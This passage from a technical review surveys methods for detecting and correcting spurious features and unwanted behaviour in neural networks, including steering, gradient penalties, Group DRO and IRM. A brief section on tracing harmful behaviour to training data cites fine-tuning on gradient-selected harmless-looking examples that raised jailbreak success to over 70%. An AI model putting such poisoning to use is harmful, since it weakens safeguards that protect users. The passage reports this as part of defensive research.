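The first stage mainly saves computation. Steering both models along 500 features takes 44,000 answers at one answer per prompt, whereas testing every feature would take about 11.5 million. The third stage makes the comparison fairer, because some features need stronger steering than others and strong enough steering along almost any direction produces nonsense.

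To check whether the steering stages were necessary, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised other sets of 20 features during fine-tuning. Penalising randomly chosen features did not reduce emergent misalignment, and penalising those with the largest activation shifts reduced it much less than penalising the features chosen by the full procedure. Many features evidently change during harmful fine-tuning without contributing much to the harm. However, the procedure tests each feature alone, so it could miss features that matter only in combination. It also relies on 44 prompts and on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

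If people can already name the concept, an SAE may not be worth the effort. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, steering with SAE features has shown no clear advantage over simpler directions in comparable settings. An SAE is easier to justify when nobody knows which contrasting prompts to write.

### What a single example teaches

Decomposing a gradient might show what an example will teach a model before the model is trained on it, whereas comparing two models shows what changed only after fine-tuning. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, illustrates this with a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

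The calculation uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations, $\nabla_{a_j}L$, at each token $j$. This is neither the output gradient nor the training gradient, but the backward pass produces it on the way to the training gradient. If the text has $T$ tokens, and SAE feature $k$ has direction $d_k$ and activation $z_{j,k}$ at token $j$, the feature's share is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} z_{j,k}\,\big(d_k\cdot\nabla_{a_j}L\big)$$

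A negative $c_k$ means that strengthening the feature where it is already active would lower the loss, so training may strengthen it. A feature with activation 2 and an inner product of −0.3 at some token contributes −0.6 there.

In the pirate text, the decomposition picked out features for maths and pirate speech, as well as for encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So". Training on this single example would strengthen all four, though the last two have little to do with the task.

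The method gives only weak evidence about what the model will learn. Goodfire calls it "somewhat hacky", and the essay gives one illustration without testing whether the shares predict the model's later behaviour. The formula also gives a share of zero to any feature that is inactive on the text, so it cannot detect a feature that training would switch on for the first time. Identifying the pirate features does not make them easy to remove either, as Goodfire reports that simply projecting them out of the gradient fails.

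### Tracing behaviour to training data

Gradients can also connect one example to another. If $g(x)$ is the training gradient for example $x$, a small update on $x$ with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on a different example $x'$ by approximately

$$-\eta\; g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

Training on $x$ makes a harmful answer $x'$ more likely when the inner product is positive. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect harmful answers, compute their gradients, and score each training example by the average similarity of its gradient to theirs.

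A full gradient has one entry for each of the model's trainable weights, which makes it too large to store for every example. Reddy and colleagues run the backward pass through only the last four layers and compress each weight matrix's gradient to 64 numbers. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They chose four layers after testing how well the compressed gradients predicted which maths problems a model had newly learned to solve. A newly solved problem scored higher than another problem about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

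The score is better at ranking examples than at identifying individual harmful ones. It separated insecure from secure code fairly well in the Mistral model, but so weakly in the Qwen model that any list of flagged examples would include many harmless ones. The gradients do not always transfer between models, so a list made for one model may be wrong for another.

Changing the training data gives more persuasive evidence. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data, and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safeguards by up to 22%, and worked better than having a language model pick out the unsafe examples. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks, which few people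 would have suspected. Reddy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen by gradient raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

Gradients can thus trace bad behaviour to training data well enough to filter a large dataset. But removing a fifth of the data presumably discards many harmless examples.

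### When nobody knows the spurious feature

All of these methods start from a known concept or from observed bad behaviour, but sometimes a classifier has good average accuracy and nobody knows what it relies on. Earlier methods for finding the examples affected by a shortcut look at the network early in training, when it has learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the exceptions. It is hard to know when to look, and researchers often choose the moment using group labels, which the methods are supposed to make unnecessary.

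Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, examines the network after training instead, on the idea that its predictions for memorised exceptions are more fragile than those it makes by a shared rule, such as one based on the background. The test blurs each training image and flags any whose predicted class changes. It takes two forward passes per image and needs no group labels.

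On Waterbirds, the test flagged about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images showed birds on mismatched backgrounds, because birds on matching backgrounds are much more common. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, sampling equally from the four resulting groups.

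| Training | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 | 85.8 |
| Balanced with flagged images | 80.8 | 88.9 |
| Balanced with true group labels | 85.8 | 92.3 |

Training with the flagged images improved worst-group accuracy more than four fifths as much as training with true labels did. Wrongly flagging an ordinary image does little harm, because it only means the network trains on that image more often.

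The result is promising but preliminary. Kumar used one dataset and one random seed, did not vary the amount of blur, and made no matched comparison with other methods. The starting point was also well below what Kirichenko and colleagues got on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Success may also depend on the kind of spurious feature. Blur removes fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour, so a forest or a lake remains recognisable while the bird becomes harder to identify. If the spurious feature were a small timestamp, blur might erase it and flip the predictions for the ordinary images instead.

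People may be able to spot the feature by looking through the flagged images, but the list does not include a name for it. For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) produces readable names automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

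A classifier does not necessarily use every pattern in its training data. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a classifier might ignore the word. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore have a language model edit texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and check whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Of ten patterns, this test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two language models trained on the same data. On sentiment classification, it confirmed none. The method can only find patterns that a language model proposes and that a line of code can express, so it would probably miss a subtle tone or attitude.

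### How a wrong direction shows itself

A common way to check a direction is to make a heatmap of the pixels that most affect $a(x)\cdot h$, the activation along the direction. A bad heatmap is a reason to reject a direction, but a good one doesn't show that the direction is accurate. For the collar, Dreyer and colleagues found that signal-CAVs highlighted the collar, whereas SVM and ridge directions sometimes also highlighted unrelated background. On the three datasets with inserted features, however, the heatmaps looked equally good for every kind of CAV, even though the measured alignments ranged from under 60% to over 90%.

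If people can add the concept to an input artificially, they can check the estimated direction much better by measuring how the activations change. Otherwise, they can at least estimate the direction again from a different sample. Pahde and colleagues note that classifier directions vary with the random seed and the strength of regularisation, particularly when data are scarce. If the estimates differ greatly, most of them must be wrong, but even a stable direction can include a feature that always accompanies the concept.

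Poor results from the correction may also indicate that a CAV points in the wrong direction. Dreyer and colleagues got weaker corrections with the less aligned CAVs, and they expect a strong penalty along a poor direction to reduce ordinary accuracy. But accuracy can also fall when the direction is right, if the network's representations of the unwanted concept and a useful one overlap.

A *matched random control* applies the same intervention to a random direction of equal size, which helps to show whether the choice of direction matters. If the random direction changes the model's behaviour about as much as the chosen one does, the effect probably comes from disturbing the activations and not from the concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of equal length as this control when it steers language models.

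## Penalising the model's sensitivity to a concept

When people know which property a network should ignore, they can add a term to the loss that grows with the network's sensitivity to that property. Training then balances fitting the labels against reducing that sensitivity. An early method of this kind worked directly on the input, so it needed no concept direction.

### Marking irrelevant pixels

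Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the parts of each input that should not affect the prediction. For images, the mark $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is irrelevant in image $n$, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

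The first term is the classification loss, the middle term penalises the squared output gradient at every pixel marked as irrelevant, and the last is a weight penalty. Ross and colleagues shrink gradients at irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge them at relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a useful gradient should be.

They tested the idea on tiny images that two different rules could classify perfectly. One rule used the four corner pixels and the other used three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule, but marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the other one. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every batch included some of them.

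A second test, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade depends on the digit in training but is random in testing. The network's accuracy was 96% on ordinary digits and 55% on the decoys, and penalising its gradients on the marked squares restored accuracy to the ordinary level. Ross and colleagues also reached that level without marking the squares, by training a second network with a penalty on its gradients at the pixels where the first network's gradients were largest. A person still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses the right features.

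Marking pixels works only if the spurious feature occupies its own region of the image. Brightness affects every pixel, so the marks must cover the whole image, and the penalty then also discourages sensitivity to the useful pixels. In a two-pixel image, for example, a network that adds the pixels responds to brightness, whereas one that subtracts the second from the first responds only to contrast. Their output gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the penalty, which is the sum of squares, is 2 for both. Brightening the image moves it along $(1,1)$, and the gradients' inner products with this direction are 2 and 0, so a penalty on sensitivity in this direction would affect only the first network.

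### RR-ClArC

Dreyer and colleagues apply such a penalty to the activations of a chosen layer. Their method, RR-ClArC (Right Reason ClArC), belongs to a family called Class Artifact Compensation, whose members all describe the unwanted feature by a concept direction $h$. Two older members change the activations themselves:

$$a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)\,h$$

*A-ClArC* does this during fine-tuning, choosing $\gamma(x)$ so that every image has the average amount of the spurious feature found in images that contain it. If every photograph appears to have a collar, the collar no longer helps to predict hair colour. *P-ClArC* needs no training and instead sets the amount at test time to the average for images without the feature. Neither method directly reduces the output's dependence on $h$, and neither can treat one class differently from another.

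RR-ClArC leaves the activations unchanged and adds the squared sensitivity to the loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

Each training step runs the image through the network, then backpropagates from the output to the chosen layer to get the output gradient. The inner product of this gradient with $h$ gives the penalty, and a second backward pass gives the training gradient of the whole loss.

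The effect is easiest to see if the layers above are linear, so that the output is $w\cdot a$ and the output gradient is simply $w$. Let $h=(1,0)$ and $w=(-2,1)$. The penalty is 4, and with $\eta\lambda=0.1$ its contribution to the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - 2\eta\lambda\,(w\cdot h)\,h = (-1.6,\,1)$$

The response along the collar direction shrinks by a fifth and the other weight stays the same. However, if a useful concept moves the activations partly along $h$, the update changes the response to that concept too.

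With several classes, the network has one logit for each, and a vector $m$ determines how the penalty combines them:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a[\,m\cdot\tilde f(a(x))\,]\cdot h\big)^2$$

Adding the logits can hide the model's sensitivity to a concept. If a collar lowers the "blonde" logit at a rate of 2 and raises the "not blonde" logit at the same rate, the sensitivities cancel and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each logit a random sign, redrawn for each image. In this example, the penalty is then 0 half the time and 16 the other half. On average it is 8, the sum of the squared sensitivities.

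RR-ClArC can correct a single class by setting that class's entry in $m$ to 1 and the rest to 0. The researchers tested this on ImageNet, with networks they had trained to associate a timestamp with the tench, a fish. Timestamps resemble features that a network legitimately uses to recognise digital clocks and scoreboards. In VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC reduced accuracy on such classes, as did RR-ClArC when applied to all classes. Applying RR-ClArC only to the tench preserved accuracy on them.

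RR-ClArC freezes the weights up to and including the chosen layer during fine-tuning. Otherwise the activations would change, and $h$ might no longer be the direction of the collar. With these weights frozen, fine-tuning can only change how the network uses its existing features, so the method suits a network that has learned the intended concept but underuses it.

The strength $\lambda$ needs tuning for each network. Dreyer and colleagues tried values from 50 to $10^{12}$ and kept the one that performed best on validation data. For hair colour, the best value was $5\times10^8$ for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 but $5\times10^{11}$ for EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy on images with the spurious feature rises with $\lambda$ until the penalty becomes so strong that it damages the network in general. Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy is a poor guide if the validation data contain the same misleading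 correlation. For their own penalty, they recommend increasing the strength until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss.

### Accuracy gained and lost

The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on clean test images and then on biased ones. The biased images all contain the spurious feature, which is the hidden message for skin lesions, extra brightness for bone age and a collar for hair colour. All the networks, including the uncorrected ones, were trained for ten more epochs.

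| Method | Skin lesions, VGG-16 | Bone age, VGG-16 | Hair colour, EfficientNet-B0 | Extra training time, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.2 / 34.9 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 96.6 / 58.3 | – |
| Pixel penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 76.7 / 42.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 95.4 / 75.6 | about 73% |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 / 49.0 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 96.8 / 55.0 | none |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 / 49.5 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | about none |
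| RR-ClArC | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 | 92.0 / 77.6 | about 20% |

Dreyer and colleagues tested three architectures on four datasets. RR-ClArC had the highest or joint highest accuracy on biased images in all twelve combinations. On skin lesions, VGG-16 gained 22.1 points on biased images and lost 1.9 on clean ones. EfficientNet-B0 gained 19.3 points on photographs with collars, but lost 4.6 on the rest.

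RR-ClArC's advantage over the older pixel penalty is less clear-cut than the ranking suggests. On hair colour, RR-ClArC is only two points better on biased images, with standard errors of nearly three points on both figures, and 3.4 points worse on clean ones. The pixel penalty can deal with the concept in that task, a collar, because it has a definite location. On extra brightness, which has no definite location, the pixel penalty gained nothing in VGG-16, 1.6 points in ResNet-18 and 5.3 in EfficientNet-B0, whereas RR-ClArC gained at least 26 points in each.

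RR-ClArC also takes less computation than the pixel penalty, because it differentiates the output back to one late layer rather than all the way to the image. In EfficientNet-B0, the pixel penalty added about 750% to training time on average, compared with about 15% for RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC also removes the need for people to mark pixels.

### Suppressing a concept only when necessary

P-ClArC needs the least computation of the ClArC methods and is sometimes the most harmful. On skin-lesion images, it reduced EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of damage to features that share a direction with the unwanted one. In the paper's example, a classifier relies on the striped hurdles in show-jumping photographs to recognise horses. Suppressing the hurdle direction also weakens the network's response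 to stripes, which it needs to recognise zebras.

The remedy, R-ClArC, applies the same projection conditionally at test time. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. If it predicts a class associated with the spurious feature, or if a separate classifier detects the feature in the image, R-ClArC removes the feature's direction and reruns the upper layers. Otherwise the first prediction stands.

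Bareeva and colleagues tested this on skin lesions with three features that occur naturally in the photographs: plasters, pen marks on the skin and light reflections. For a second test set, they added a reflection to every image. These are the results for VGG-16:

| When the correction applies | Clean images (%) | Reflection added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 79.5 | 20.1 |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 63.8 | 56.8 |
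| Associated class predicted | 78.2 | 47.7 |
| Feature detected | 79.2 | 27.6 |
| Both | 79.2 | 27.4 |

The class condition is the best compromise here, keeping about three quarters of P-ClArC's gain on altered images while losing 1.3 points on clean ones. Detection did much worse, partly because the detectors can miss the feature. R-ClArC also leaves the weights unchanged, so the network still relies on the reflection whenever the correction isn't applied. It is useful when retraining is impractical, but a gradient penalty is meant to remove the reliance itself.

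### Borrowing the concept from another network

A direction estimated inside a biased network may already contain the bias. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, show this with coloured digits. Every zero in their training data is red, and the trained network's direction for "red" mixes the colour with the digit. They instead take the direction from DINO, a large vision model trained on many images without labels. A small autoencoder translates DINO's activations into those of the biased network, using only the images that illustrate the concept. A linear classifier then finds the direction in the translated activations.

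Their penalty is the absolute cosine of the angle between this direction and the derivative of a loss $L_o$ with respect to the activations:

$$L_C(x) = \big|\cos\big(\nabla_a L_o,\;h\big)\big|$$

Unlike the squared inner product in RR-ClArC, the cosine ignores the gradient's length. Training must therefore reduce the cosine by turning the gradient away from $h$, rather than by making the network less sensitive to everything. Using $1-L_C$ instead makes the network more sensitive to a concept.

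Gupta and colleagues got better results after replacing $L_o$ with a *prototype loss*, the average squared distance between an image's activation and several cluster centres $P_k$ for its class. If $\bar P$ is the mean of the $K$ centres, the derivative is

$$\nabla_a\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert a-P_k\rVert^2 = 2\,(a-\bar P)$$

This loss is zero when an image differs from its class average in a direction perpendicular to the concept. It therefore acts on how the network represents the concept, without involving the later layers. The change raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 30.9% to 41.8%.

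The next table compares accuracy on three sets of altered digits. In the first, the test images reverse the colours used in training. In the third, the spurious feature is a texture that fills the digit.

| Digits with | No correction | Pixel penalty | Concept distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading colours | 0.1 | 0.1 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| Grey squares | 52.8 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Misleading textures | 11.2 | 11.4 | 48.8 | 56.6 |

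The pixel penalty works on the squares but fails when colour or texture occupies the same pixels as the digit. Concept distillation helps in all three cases, although the model still misclassifies half of the coloured digits even with both penalties. The results of distillation also depend on how the teacher network was trained. With a small teacher trained on digits that all had the misleading colours, accuracy was 23.6%, compared with 27.0% for a direction found without any teacher.

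The gain was smaller on photographs of faces, where the task was to classify gender and the training images showed young women and old men. Accuracy on old women and young men rose from 56.9% to 63%. Gupta and colleagues also present the *TCAV score* as evidence. Dreyer and colleagues define it as the share of images containing the feature for which the output rises along the concept direction. The score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.13, but a network unaffected by age should score about 0.5, so 0.13 could mean that the influence has reversed. The score also doesn't measure how steeply the output rises or falls. The uncorrected network for coloured digits scored 0.52, close to the value expected with no influence, yet it got almost every test image wrong.

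### Guiding relevance in vision transformers

A *vision transformer* divides an image into patches and processes them together. Raw gradients often give unstable explanations of its predictions, so *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses *relevance* instead. The method distributes the predicted class's score backwards through the layers, so that the shares add up to the original score. This gives a map of how much each patch contributed, scaled from 0 to 1.

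No person draws the masks. GPT-4o-mini proposes visible concepts for each class, such as "long beak" or "wings" for a bird, and an image-segmentation model finds them in the training pictures. If $S$ is the set of patches that show at least one of these concepts, $\bar S$ is the rest, and $\Phi_p$ is the relevance of patch $p$, the two main terms are

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p, \qquad L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

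A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum in the second term, but one with a relevance of 0.1 adds only 0.1. A third term keeps the classifications stable by rewarding confidence in the class the network already predicts.

Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. One of the five robustness tests was ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong. In a comparison of different masks, the transformer ViT-B improved from 16.1% to 26.1% on this test, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose by a point. Averaged over four models, the gain on ImageNet-A was 8.0 points for classes absent from the fine-tuning data and 7.3 for classes included in it, so the networks evidently learned something that wasn't specific to the fine-tuning classes.

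The evidence that the concepts themselves matter is weaker. Masks of the whole object, without named parts, gave 24.1%, two points lower. But Elisha and colleagues report three scores for the corrected ViT-B on ImageNet-A in different tables, from 24.1% to 27.8%, so a two-point difference means little. Removing only $L_{\text{out}}$ lowered accuracy from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing only $L_{\text{in}}$ did not change it. On these images, most of the benefit seems to come from discouraging reliance on the background.

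### Objections to gradient penalties

An output gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a real collar is a large one. Let $s$ be the amount of collar along the concept direction, from 0 for none to 1 for a typical collar, and suppose that the output depends on it as

$$u(s) = 3s^2-2s^3, \qquad u'(s) = 6s(1-s)$$

The slope is zero at $s=0$ and $s=1$, so the penalty is zero if every training image has one of those two values, even though adding a collar changes the output from 0 to 1.

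Real collars vary, and an image with $s=0.5$ has a slope of 1.5, which the penalty would act on. The total change equals the average slope between the two ends, so penalising the slope at random points between them would also prevent this failure. If the layers above the chosen one are linear, the slope is the same everywhere and zero slope does mean the concept has no effect. The objection therefore matters most for penalties on pixels or early layers, which are followed by many non-linear steps.

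Results on biased images are a better test than the slope, because they include the whole effect of the feature. RR-ClArC reduces this effect but does not always remove it. In EfficientNet-B0, the average sensitivity to the collar direction fell to zero at the reported precision, but the share of relevance on the collar itself fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. Accuracy was still 14 points lower on images with collars than on those without. This could be due to a curved response, as in the example, or to an inaccurate direction that misses part of how the network represents collars.

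Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a different problem. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the predictions or the loss. A small logit gradient therefore does not necessarily mean that the prediction is insensitive.

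This problem does not affect the penalty of Ross and colleagues, who differentiate log-probabilities, because $g$ cancels out of them. RR-ClArC uses logits, but its random signs largely prevent the problem when it corrects all classes, because the average penalty is zero only if every logit is insensitive to the concept. The version that corrects a single class is still affected. In the earlier example, the collar changes the "blonde" logit at a rate of −2 and the "not blonde" logit at a rate of 2. If training adds 2 to both rates, they become 0 and 4. The penalty on "blonde" falls to zero, but the difference between the logits, and so the prediction, is as sensitive to the collar as before.

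It is not known how often this happens in training. Penalising log-probabilities would prevent it in theory, but when Dreyer and colleagues tried this in RR-ClArC, it did not remove the reliance on timestamps in ImageNet. Penalising logits gave more stable results overall.

The last objection is that these methods may work by restraining the network in general, not by correcting a particular concept. Shrestha and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in models that answer questions about images, guidance towards irrelevant cues gave similar gains to guidance towards relevant ones. Ross and colleagues also note that penalising the gradient at every pixel can improve generalisation. The same objection could apply to the faces experiment by Gupta and colleagues, where four different choices of concept images all gave results between 62.8% and 63%. They interpret this as stability, but the results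 would also be similar if the choice of concept hardly mattered.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In the experiment with two rules, marking the corners made the network switch to the rule that did not use them, so the effect was specific to the marked region. The pixel penalty is also a rough control for RR-ClArC, because it covers the whole image when the spurious feature has no location. On skin lesions, it improved VGG-16 by 7.9 points on biased images, about a third of the gain from the concept direction. On bone age, it did not improve the same network. Accurate directions also worked better than inaccurate ones. But Dreyer and colleagues did not test a random direction of equal size, so it is uncertain how much of RR-ClArC's gain depends on choosing the right concept.

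## Using groups and environments to change the gradient

RR-ClArC and similar penalties need a concept direction. Without one, people may still be able to divide the training data by group or environment. An *environment* label records only where or when an example was collected, such as the hospital, camera or year. Many organisations already keep such records, and people can use them without knowing which feature is spurious. The methods in this section compare losses or training gradients between parts of the data and change the weight update accordingly.

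### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues call their method *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas Group DRO minimises the largest of the group losses $L_g$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

Training only on whichever group is currently worst tends to be unstable. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and alternates between two updates:

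$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{k} q_{k}\,e^{\eta_q L_{k}(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_g q_g\,\nabla_\theta L_g(\theta)$$

The update to $\theta$ is an ordinary training step that uses a weighted average of the groups' gradients. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 2, and $\eta_q = 0.1$. After one update the weights are 0.46 and 0.54. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would reach 0.14 and 0.86, and the training gradient would come mostly from the group with the higher loss.

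Reweighting has little effect once a network has memorised every training example, because every group's gradient is then close to zero. On CelebA's worst group, Group DRO with standard settings did no better than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by increasing the weight penalty at least a thousandfold or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy (%) for ordinary training, then for Group DRO.

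| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, limiting how closely the network could fit the training data made ordinary training worse, because a network that cannot fit every example keeps its average loss low by fitting the rare group poorly. Group DRO prevents this, but it lowers average accuracy by up to three points.

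Small groups still overfit more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land. With a strong weight penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling put too much weight on a rare MultiNLI group that was already easy to fit, a mistake that Group DRO's adaptive weights avoid. Both methods guard against changes in the mix of groups but not against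 shifts within a group.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO can treat environments as groups, but this often fails to remove a spurious feature, because the feature may be useful in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand in green pastures in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% from another. A network can reduce its loss in either country by relying on the pasture. The paper also shows that, under standard technical conditions, a solution to worst-case training such as group DRO is a stationary point of some fixed weighted average of the environments' losses, so worst-case training will not discard the pasture if it is helpful under every such average.

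However, the strength of the link between cows and pastures varies, whereas a cow's shape should be equally informative everywhere. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) therefore looks for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. That problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_e\left[L_e(\theta) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial v}L_e(v\cdot f_\theta)\Big|_{v=1}\right)^2\right]$$

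Here $L_e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $f_\theta$ is the network's output, and $v$ is a dummy multiplier that always equals 1. The derivative is zero if scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. A network that relies on a feature whose reliability varies between environments is too confident in some and not confident enough in others, so it receives a penalty.

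A small example shows the size of the effect. Let the labels be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and let every feature have mean zero and variance one. A spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in environment A and 0.4 in environment B, while a core feature has a correlation of 0.5 in both. A predictor that multiplies one feature by a weight $w$ has the expected squared loss, or *risk*,

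$$R_e(w) = 1 - 2w r_e + w^2$$

where $r_e$ is the feature's correlation with the label. For the spurious feature, the average correlation is 0.6, so the best single weight is 0.6 and the mean risk is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. For the core feature, the best weight is 0.5 and the mean risk is 0.75. Ordinary training, if it had to choose, would choose the spurious feature.

The derivative in the IRM penalty is $2w(w - r_e)$. For the spurious predictor, it is $2\times0.6\times(0.6-0.8) = -0.24$ in A and $+0.24$ in B, so the mean penalty is 0.0576. For the core predictor it is zero in both. Between these two, the core predictor wins once

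$$0.64 + 0.0576\,\lambda > 0.75, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda > 1.91$$

A real network can use both features. The next table assumes they are independent given the label and includes a new environment where the spurious correlation is −0.8.

| Predictor | Spurious and core weights | Risk in A | Risk in B | Mean risk | IRM penalty | Risk in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious only | 0.60, 0 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.0576 | 2.32 |
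| Core only | 0, 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both, lowest mean risk | 0.49, 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.0164 | 1.67 |
| Both, lowest risk in the worse environment | 0.31, 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.0099 | 1.24 |

Minimising the risk in the worse environment, as Group DRO would, only reduces the spurious weight from 0.49 to 0.31. The IRM penalty on the combined predictors is small, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 13.5 before the core predictor beats the one with the lowest mean risk. Any finite $\lambda$ leaves some weight on the spurious feature.

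IRM can also fail completely if there are too few environments. For example, the data could contain another spurious feature, independent of the others given the label, with a correlation of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. The sum of the two spurious features would then be equally informative in both environments. With the best weight on the sum, about 0.45, the risk is 0.45 and the penalty is zero, so this predictor has a lower IRM objective than the core one however large $\lambda$ is. A third environment where both correlations were 0.8 would make its penalty positive. But photographs contain many incidental features, and a dataset seldom comes from more than a handful of environments.

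Soon after IRM was introduced, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) showed that it isn't guaranteed to work on non-linear data, according to *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021). Non-linear data is where people would want to use a neural network.

### Comparing gradients across environments

Averaging the environments' gradients hides any disagreement between them. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two chess books. The first, an example that Pezeshki and colleagues borrowed, marks the best moves with red arrows, and the second has handwritten solutions. A reader of both books could learn to follow the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other without learning any chess. A rule that accepts only lessons supported by both books would exclude these shortcuts, because each works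 in only one book.

Their *AND-mask* applies this rule to each weight separately. If $g_{e,j}$ is the gradient of the loss in environment $e$ with respect to weight $j$, and there are $d$ environments, the mask is

$$m_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\sum_e \operatorname{sign}(g_{e,j})\right| \ge \tau d\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training multiplies the average gradient by $m_j$ before updating the weight. With two environments and any positive threshold $\tau$, the gradients must have the same sign for the weight to be updated. Gradients of 1.2 and −0.2 average 0.5, which ordinary training would use, but the mask sets it to zero. Gradients of 1.2 and 0.9 have the same sign, so training uses their full average of 1.05. With ten environments and $\tau = 0.8$, at least nine signs must agree.

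The mask is good at blocking noise. If ten environments produced gradients with random signs, the chance of all ten signs agreeing would be 1 in 512. Parascandolo and colleagues report that the method stopped a network from memorising random labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and improved performance on unseen levels of a video game.

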